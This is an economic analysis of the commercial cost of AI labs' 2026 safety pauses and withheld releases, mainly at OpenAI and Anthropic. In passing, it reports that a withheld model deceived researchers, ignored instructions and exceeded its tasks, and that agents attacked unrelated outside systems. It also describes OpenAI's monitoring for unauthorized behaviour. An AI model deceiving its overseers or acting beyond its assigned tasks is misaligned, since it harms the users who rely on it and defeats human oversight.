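| By September 11 | Stops new ChatGPT Pro sign-ups | |
| September 20 | Pauses training and testing of its strongest models | |
| September 22 | Releases GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
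| September 28 | Confirms it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| October 1 | Resumes training | |
| November 9 | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Mid-November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | |

### The model OpenAI dropped

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond the tasks they gave it. OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

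Ray wrote that OpenAI had shelved the model and Gangwar that it had canceled it, while Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called the decision a delay. Financially, "delay" is the most accurate description. GPT-6.1 Astra never went on sale, but GPT-6.2 Astra did in mid-November, between two and seven weeks after the October date OpenAI had in mind for GPT-6.1 Astra. The company lost what GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned in those weeks, after which customers had a newer model.

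Some outsiders doubted that safety was the real reason for OpenAI's caution. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, quoted online commenters who wondered in August whether a "safety pause" might become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. In late September, experts interviewed for BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026) doubted that OpenAI would give its rivals time and thought publicity might be part of the motive.

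Disappointing performance seems unlikely to be the only reason OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. A lab can quietly skip a weak model, since customers rarely know what it planned to sell, and OpenAI gained nothing obvious from reports that its next flagship lied to the company's researchers. If the model was simply disappointing, though, OpenAI lost almost nothing by withholding it. The suspicion that OpenAI gave up little is harder to dismiss for the training pauses, because outsiders couldn't check how the interrupted runs had been going.

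### Cheaper models, then a stronger Claude

The September pause did not stop OpenAI from releasing models that were already finished. On September 22, two days into the pause, it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which are cheaper than GPT-6 Astra and meant for everyday work. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 within hours. Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?* that OpenAI set its API prices 50% below the promotional prices it was already charging for GPT-5.6, and below Anthropic's prices for Opus 5.5. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 matched its flagship at the time, Fable 5.1, at a much lower running cost, and that two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, would follow in the coming weeks.

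These were the first releases since Amodei and Altman had both called for the industry to slow down together. Kharazian told Nolan that the two labs were in a price war that reduced what they could earn from AI. They were releasing cheaper models, which businesses then moved to, and cutting the prices of their most expensive ones. Companies were also watching their AI budgets, so fewer customers wanted to pay for the new top model that a lab might have lacked in October.

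Anthropic took the lead in raw ability seven weeks later with Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9. It scored 174 on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equals roughly four months of progress.

OpenAI caught up in about a week. Epoch AI reported on November 17 that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. The same day, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Fable 5.2, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

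OpenAI's releases hardly slowed down. The company previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26 and released GPT-6 Astra 69 days later. GPT-6.2 Astra followed about ten and a half weeks after that, a gap only a few days longer, even though OpenAI had paused training and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in between. Without the safety problems, customers would have had an extra flagship in October.

### Customers OpenAI couldn't serve

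OpenAI was short of computing power before the September pause began. By September 11, about a week after GPT-6 Astra's launch, it had stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan, because people were using Astra heavily. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI wanted to preserve capacity for existing subscribers.

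The people OpenAI turned away were willing to pay $200 a month, ten times the ordinary subscription price, and could sign up for Claude immediately. If, hypothetically, 100,000 of them had wanted to join, OpenAI would have given up $20 million a month. Delaying a model can lose revenue in the same way, but OpenAI did not freeze sign-ups for safety reasons. If heavy users moved to Anthropic in September, the freeze could be the reason, so attributing the move to the training pause could overstate the pause's cost.

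The shortage also reduces what OpenAI lost by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. A model built for long tasks without supervision uses a lot of computing power because it runs for as long as the task lasts. If OpenAI could not serve everyone who wanted GPT-6 Astra in September, much of the demand for a better version in October would have had to be met with the same machines. OpenAI would mostly have moved existing subscribers from one model to the other, and those on a flat fee pay the same for either.

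The shortage may have been limited to Astra, or it may have eased by late September. A company with no spare capacity would be unlikely to halve its API prices, as OpenAI did on September 22. OpenAI attributed the cuts to better caching (storing and reusing earlier computation) and more efficient ways of running its models. Cheaper models also relieve a shortage, because customers who move from Astra to Sol free machines for others.

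After the July incident, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system that scans its models' activity for signs of unauthorized behavior. The system will keep using computing power on the same machines after the pauses end. OpenAI estimated that it adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. Monitoring is required for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and from August 7 it was also required for all use of Astra with tools. Constantin reported that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring.

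If a quarter of OpenAI's machines were doing work that needed monitoring, again an invented figure, the extra load would take up about 5% of its total capacity for as long as the rule lasts. Over a year, that equals about 18 days of the whole company's computing. A permanent safety measure can therefore take up more computing capacity than an 11-day pause, although it attracts much less attention.

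### "At a real competitive cost"

On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". In the same piece, they urged labs to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious labs are not left behind. Altman and Brockman therefore had a reason to stress the loss, since the argument for making rivals pause too is stronger the more a lab loses by pausing alone.

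Altman had wanted rival labs to pause too. Siddiqui reported that he told staff at an all-hands meeting, by September 11, that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with them. Nine days after that report, OpenAI unilaterally stopped training. Anthropic had said in August that it did not need to slow down, though it also paused some training that year.

In August OpenAI had instead described "great cost and delays to frontier research". That claim is easy to accept, since stopping research delays it. A competitive cost means that OpenAI lost ground to other companies, which should eventually show up in its user numbers, sales or models' standing.

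ChatGPT's growth seems to have slowed sharply just after the pause, which is weak evidence that the pause hurt it. OpenAI's count of weekly users rose by about 200 million between August and late September but barely moved between then and December. But the figures are rounded, so the actual gain from September to December could have been almost 100 million. Students returning to school probably pushed September's figure up. Consumers also take little notice of frontier models, and it's hard to imagine many of them leaving ChatGPT because OpenAI had stopped a training run they couldn't see.

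Businesses are likely to react faster. OpenAI's share of business customers on Ramp stopped growing in October but did not fall, while Anthropic's and SpaceXAI's grew. This is the best evidence of a loss from withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI would otherwise have launched that month. The evidence is still weak, because most of Ramp's customers spend very little and OpenAI's token sales there grew faster than Anthropic's in October.

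Revenue figures can't yet show how much these decisions cost OpenAI. The latest quarterly figure reported in the press, $6.7 billion for the second quarter, predates both pauses. It was up 18% on the first quarter, and 刘 relayed reports that investors found this disappointing next to Anthropic's growth. Sales then grew quickly during the first pause. Any effect of the September decisions would appear in fourth-quarter results, which OpenAI has not yet closed.

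The rankings are evidence against Altman and Brockman's account. GPT-6 Astra held the record on Epoch AI's index from its release until November 9, about nine and a half weeks, which is longer than a typical lead. OpenAI therefore had the top model throughout the September pause and October, and then trailed Anthropic for about a week. If OpenAI had suffered serious competitive damage by the end of November, it would presumably have been further behind.

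### What the withheld release cost

Of these decisions, only dropping GPT-6.1 Astra should already have a visible cost, because the lost sales fell in October and early November. At $200 million a week, the upper limit estimated for GPT-5.6, two to seven weeks without GPT-6.1 Astra would have meant $400 million to $1.4 billion in lost sales.

The real figure must be much lower than the upper limit. GPT-5.6 replaced a model that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had beaten on a coding test, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra would have replaced a month-old model that led Epoch AI's index. Many of its users would have come from GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI may not have had the machines to serve the rest. A quarter of the upper limit, or $100 million to $350 million, seems a generous estimate. That is at most about a tenth of one month's sales, since OpenAI was taking in more than $3.3 billion a month at the end of August.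 A loss of that size would be hard to distinguish from the effects of the price cuts and the sign-up freeze.

GPT-6.1 Astra might have earned more than this from unsupervised work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gives results on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of the projects and GPT-6 Astra on about 21%. A company that wanted to hand over whole projects in early November had a strong reason to choose Claude, and GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be better than GPT-6 Astra at this kind of work.

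However, the GPT-6.1 Astra that OpenAI had in October ignored instructions, misled the people checking its work and did things nobody had asked for. Customers who give a model unsupervised access to their files and accounts care more about those faults than about a benchmark score. Withholding the model should therefore be compared with a faulty launch, in which OpenAI would have had to refund customers, apologize or withdraw the model after companies had begun to rely on it. Google's experience with Bard suggests that a hurried launch can badly damage a company's reputation in a day. Given that risk, OpenAI may well have been better off withholding the model.

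### What the pauses cost

The losses from the training pauses are not visible yet because OpenAI has not released most of the models it would have been training on September 20. Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to launch new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases, according to 刘. GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna all came out close to their normal schedule because their training was largely done. GPT-6.2 Astra may have arrived a week or two late, but only OpenAI knows whether it did.

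If the pause delays every later release by 11 days, OpenAI loses 11 days of revenue growth. Its monthly revenue was rising by about $415 million a month over the summer, so each later month would bring in about $150 million less, or $1.8 billion over a year if OpenAI never made up the time. Like the similar estimate for Anthropic, this is an upper limit, particularly because work on data, tools and evaluation for later models can continue while a training run is paused.

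A lab can also make up lost time by running more machines afterward. OpenAI's revenue of $6.7 billion and operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter imply costs of $19 billion, or about $209 million a day. If a tenth of that paid for the work that stopped, an assumption that could easily be wrong by a factor of two, 11 days of that work cost about $230 million. Spending that money again would avoid the delay to later releases, so adding it to the $1.8 billion would count the same loss twice. OpenAI would rather pay $230 million once than lose $150 million every month.

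A lab that can't find enough machines for its customers will struggle to find extra ones to catch up on training. The shortage of computing power in the fall of 2026 therefore probably reduced OpenAI's loss from withholding a model but increased its loss from pausing training. The idle training machines may have helped serve customers during the 11-day pause, particularly since Sol and Luna launched in the middle of it, but that would have recovered only part of the loss.

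The delay to OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run may matter most. That run was on hold on August 18, after the two-week pause had ended, and the September pause came only a month later. A lab's largest run usually produces its next big advance, and delaying it by two months would use up a typical lead. If the launch of OpenAI's next major model slips well into 2027 while its smaller updates keep arriving every ten weeks, that would be the first solid evidence that the delays hurt its competitive position.

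Even then, OpenAI would have fallen behind only if its rivals had kept going. Anthropic's postponement of at least six weeks is longer than OpenAI's two announced pauses, which totaled 25 days. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) also covered Anthropic's postponement.

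## What labs say delay costs them

Altman and Brockman wrote about the "real competitive cost" of OpenAI's September pause in an essay that also asked for limits on every lab. Outsiders can't check such a claim directly, but they can compare what a lab tells different audiences. Anthropic offers the best comparison because in 2026 it wrote about the cost of caution in a safety policy, a prospectus for investors and two essays by its chief executive. The prospectus and one of the essays mention what appears to be the same delay.

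### Anthropic's safety policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The company promised not to train or deploy models with certain dangerous abilities until it had adequate safeguards. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes the original promise as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". A lab that keeps such a promise accepts any commercial losses that follow. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly toward a catastrophe, but not because a competitor was winning its customers.

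A lab can also avoid a delay by changing the requirement. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk, because its many users were more likely to reach dangerous abilities through a jailbreak. The argument is reasonable, but the timing suggests the launch date had some influence.

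Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026 and removed the unilateral promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that every lab with such a model be able to show that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal or misuse it. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research projects, detailed logs of its internal AI development and published risk reports. It wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

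Anthropic's reason is that labs face a collective action problem, in which everyone would be safer if all labs were careful but no lab can make the world safe alone. It argued that if one lab paused while others continued, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research.

The argument concerns influence rather than money. It depends on how quickly a lab that pauses loses influence, and Anthropic conceded in the policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Its own history suggests that influence fades slowly, since it was still a frontier lab after holding back both its first Claude and Mythos Preview. But both delays lasted less than a year, and a lab that had to wait until it could keep out a major government's spies might wait much longer.

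Anthropic has reasons both to understate and to overstate what it would lose by pausing alone. Regulators, safety researchers and its own staff read these policies, and it wants them to believe that it would stop if it had to. But the larger the loss appears, the easier it is for Anthropic to excuse the weaker promise and to argue that governments should impose rules on every lab.

### Promises that depend on rivals

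An appendix to the policy covers competitors. Two of its three commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that help double the pace of AI progress. Models may soon meet the second test. Ortutay reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

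| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' protections | Yes, until it has done so |
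| A competitor adopts a clearly better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic promises to delay only where it would lose little by waiting. In the table's first row, no rival is close enough to take its customers, and in the second, every rival carries the same burden. The table has no row for a close rival with weaker safeguards, which is the situation executives mean when they say they would lose too much by waiting. Leads are typically one to two months now, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is close.

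In April, Anthropic also wrote into version 3.1 that it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover. This wording leaves it free to act as it did with Mythos Preview but doesn't oblige it to do anything.

When OpenAI revised its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

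On paper, OpenAI's provision is narrower than Anthropic's. A rival has to release something risky first, and OpenAI has to tell the public before it loosens anything. Anthropic dropped its commitment in advance, so it doesn't have to wait for a rival's release, although it now publishes risk reports and submits them to outside reviewers. Both approaches limit how much a lab can lose by being careful, because the lab can stop being careful if those losses grow. But one reckless release could then lower standards at several labs within weeks.

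### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned in its prospectus, filed on October 26, 2026, that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company also disclosed that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to guard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. EconoTimes reported no estimate of what the delay would cost.

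The filing also covers the danger of going too fast. Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. It admitted that its safeguards were incomplete and that people had already found ways around them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). A company that can't insure against a disaster has to bear the loss itself, up to the point of bankruptcy. Any delay that makes such a disaster less likely therefore has financial value, which should be subtracted from the cost of the delay.

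According to Mowshowitz's close reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having its AI build better AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. Ordinary delays cost a lab some months of sales, but on this view a lab that falls behind in self-improving AI eventually loses its whole business.

Five weeks later, Amodei proposed a legal limit on this same use of AI. The two positions are consistent if the limit binds every lab, since no lab would then gain by ignoring it, but they are hard to reconcile if Anthropic has to observe it alone. Mowshowitz had concluded in October that Anthropic would not have to, except for admitting outside evaluators.

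Securities law encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, because shareholders may sue over an omission. A warning that safety measures "may" slow growth therefore doesn't show that Anthropic expects them to. But a company selling shares wants buyers to believe it will protect its growth. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

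Outside shareholders have little power to make Anthropic release a model. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the law requires the company to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect most of the board. Investors who dislike a delay can sell their shares, which lowers the value of the founders' and employees' holdings, but they can't outvote the founders.

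Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The company raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The prospectus disclosed the delay, so investors could have known about it before paying $83 a share. The sale valued Anthropic at less than many had expected, but the cause was more likely the weeks-long fall in AI stocks than the late training run.

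### Amodei's two essays on pacing

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs should slow down so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

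His plan had three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which would not slow development by itself. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a lab pacing alone would sacrifice some.

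On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down alone after all, moving the start of pretraining from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its next model (how well the model follows human intentions and values). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

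This is apparently the delay that Anthropic had already described to investors. It told them of a delay of "more than a month" to prevent theft, alongside a warning about revenue. The essay describes a "very substantial" delay of at least six weeks, and presents it as support for safety in general and an example for lawmakers to follow.

Amodei had good reasons to make the delay sound costly. Nolan wrote that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that days earlier a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Recruits who care about safety were also watching, and a delay makes a stronger case for regulation if it is costly. But Anthropic also had new shareholders, who might have sold if he made the delay sound too expensive. He called it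 "very substantial" anyway, which suggests he wasn't very worried about them.

### How much a six-week postponement matters

Amodei bases his argument on the short gaps between US labs. He said these labs are also rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead and erase the lead of a typical recent model.

That comparison assumes that a six-week delay in pretraining sets Anthropic back by six weeks. Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which models the path to very advanced AI, disputed this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He estimated that the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought his model slightly understated the effect. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so most of the progress that feeds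 into later models continues.

The gap between the two estimates is worth a lot of money because Anthropic's monthly revenue was rising by about $600 million a month in the third quarter of 2026. The table gives upper limits, calculated as if Anthropic never made up the lost time.

| How far the delay sets Anthropic back | Revenue lost each month | Revenue lost over a year |
|---|---|---|
| The full six weeks | about $830 million | about $10 billion |
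| Two to three days, Lifland's median | $40 million to $60 million | $470 million to $710 million |

The second row probably understates the commercial loss, because Lifland was modeling dangerous abilities, not sales. The next model could go on sale weeks late even if Anthropic's research had hardly slowed. But the first row leaves out everything Anthropic can do to catch up or to use the idle machines in the meantime. The true figure is likely to be nearer the second row, unless Anthropic extends the delay.

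Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait Anthropic is trying out would slow it more than the six-week postponement that got most of the headlines. The wait's effects add up because it applies to every model that advances the frontier, while the postponement happens once. If Anthropic kept the rule while AI took over AI research, he predicted, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended to lawmakers would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

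Amodei said Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical people, mainly from teams that train and run its models, to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. If the people who would have improved Claude spend a year on security, Anthropic may lose more than it does from a late start in January. Outsiders can't estimate this loss without knowing what those people would have built.

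Lifland's criticism reflects how much slowing he thinks is necessary. He believes that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years and probably an agreement with China, and he wants labs to pause AI research as soon as possible. Any six-week delay looks small by comparison. But his estimate doesn't depend on that goal, and he praised the 14-day wait, so he wasn't simply dismissing whatever Anthropic did.

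Some people doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose such a public deception. The prospectus is better evidence that the delay is real, because inventing one there would mislead investors. But it doesn't show whether the machines and researchers would otherwise have been working on the new model.

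### Earlier sacrifices

Amodei wrote in a November essay that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead to serve its mission. The essay gives no examples there, only a link to one of his posts on X. Four decisions from the company's history fit the claim.

| Decision | What Anthropic gave up | Evidence of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the first Claude off the market, 2022 | A chance to lead in consumer chatbots | Amodei's own judgment; nobody can measure it |
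| Keeping Mythos Preview off general sale, April to June 2026 | Perhaps $365 million to $730 million in sales | An estimate from later sales of Fable 5 |
| Refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude, February 2026 | Federal customers | Anthropic warned investors of "material revenue losses" |
| Keeping Fable users' data for 30 days, from June 2026 | Some business customers | Anthropic admitted "real costs" |

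The clearest example of a sacrifice is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute shows that Anthropic will sometimes lose a large customer on principle. It doesn't show what delay costs, because Anthropic lost those sales through a government order while its models stayed on the market.

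Anthropic plausibly lost a large part of its lead only through the 2022 hold, since rivals had nothing better to sell during the Mythos hold. So "many points" fairly describes the choices, but "substantial chunks" of lead seems to describe only one of them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged Anthropic's record mixed. He wrote that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, that it sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decision in ways outsiders can't see. Events in February 2026 support his view. That month, Anthropic accepted a dispute with the US government over how the military could use Claude, but it also dropped its promise to keep its models safe whatever rivals did.

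Mowshowitz also questioned whether Anthropic needs its lead. Amodei's "Race to the Top" strategy is to show that careful practices work commercially, so that competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei said this works best for the leading company but admitted it still works from behind. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic could then do it from second place, without speeding up the whole field. If he is right, a lab that slips to second loses less influence than Anthropic's safety policy implies, and one of the main arguments against pausing alone is weaker. Mowshowitz also thought the standard Anthropic holds up as the "top" was badly inadequate.

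However, being first could matter more to a lab's income than to its influence. Amodei's only evidence for how competitors respond was his experience of recruiting, in which he said rivals copied whatever attracted candidates to Anthropic. Candidates might be less interested in a lab that had fallen far behind, but one a few weeks behind would lose little of its appeal.

### Anthropic's shares as a test

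AI stocks fell in November and rebounded at the end of the month, which is another reason not to attribute Anthropic's 15.86% rise on November 30 to the delay. The table draws on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026); Moadel's *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (2026); EconoTimes' market report for November 30; Ortutay; and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

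| Date | Anthropic's shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| November 19 | Closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price | Nasdaq index down 2.3% |
| November 24 | Down 9% in early trading, below the $83 offer price | CoreWeave and Nebius down 8% |
| November 27 | Up 10.98%, to $91.88 | US indexes up |
| November 30 | Up 15.86%, to $106.45 | Nasdaq index up 1.45% |
| December 3 | Record high of $123.18 during the day | Some cybersecurity shares up |

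US indexes were at seven-month lows on the first of those days (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). CoreWeave and Nebius rent out computing power to AI developers, and investors tend to trade them together with other AI shares, so they are a better comparison for Anthropic than the whole Nasdaq. In the week to December 2, Anthropic rose 34%, CoreWeave 23% and Nebius 18% (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*). Most of Anthropic's gain therefore matched a general recovery in AI shares, which leaves about 11 to 16 percentage points to explain.

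Some of those points came before the essay. Anthropic's shares had climbed 12% by the Friday, from $81.91 to $91.88. They rose another 20% over the next three days, and it is impossible to separate the effects of the encryption story, new analysts' ratings and the essay on that second rise.

Amodei's essay was out before trading began on Monday, and Nolan reported that the shares rose about 7% at the open. Traders were also reacting to weekend rumors about encryption, so 7% is a better upper limit for the essay's effect than the full-day gain of 15.86%. But Anthropic's shares had moved by 9% and 11% on two other days in the same week, one down and one up, so a 7% move could easily be chance.

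The encryption story probably doesn't explain the whole rise either. On December 1, Anthropic said its finding had no practical consequences for today's security systems, according to Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, a digest of news coverage. The shares kept rising that day and reached their record two days later, while US agencies were also playing down the threat. However, investors may have cared more about the ability the model had shown than about the finding's practical use.

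The event study is also weaker because the announcement was only partly news. EconoTimes had reported the pretraining delay on November 19, citing the prospectus, so careful investors already knew about it. On November 30 they learned the delay's exact length, that Amodei might extend it, and what laws he wanted.

Even if the announcement had been a complete surprise, the share price would not have shown how much the delay cost. Anthropic was worth about $1.2 trillion before the announcement. If the delay reduced sales by the full $10 billion over a year, the lost profit would be about $8.5 billion, or 0.7% of the company's value. A 0.7% fall would be undetectable in shares that moved by around 10% on several days within two weeks.

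Analysts' comments are more useful here than the share price. Ygal Arounian of the brokerage Wedbush expected no "material impacts" on revenue unless Anthropic extended the delay, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). He wrote that investors already expected short delays, given the company's track record. If so, the $83 offer price already reflected some cost of caution, and only a delay longer than investors expected should lower the share price. But analysts have their own bias, and none of those MarketWatch cited from FactSet data recommended selling.

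OpenAI's investors were more hesitant that week. The company had cut its fundraising target from $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to a Financial Times report relayed by MarketWatch. The report attributed the cut to worries about OpenAI's valuation and its ability to raise cash, along with pressure from Anthropic's share sale. OpenAI's delays since August could in principle have contributed, but investors had more obvious worries than its training pauses, such as its heavy losses.

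January may provide a better test. If Anthropic postpones pretraining again, investors won't already know about it from the prospectus, and there will be about two months of trading history to show how much the shares move on a normal day.
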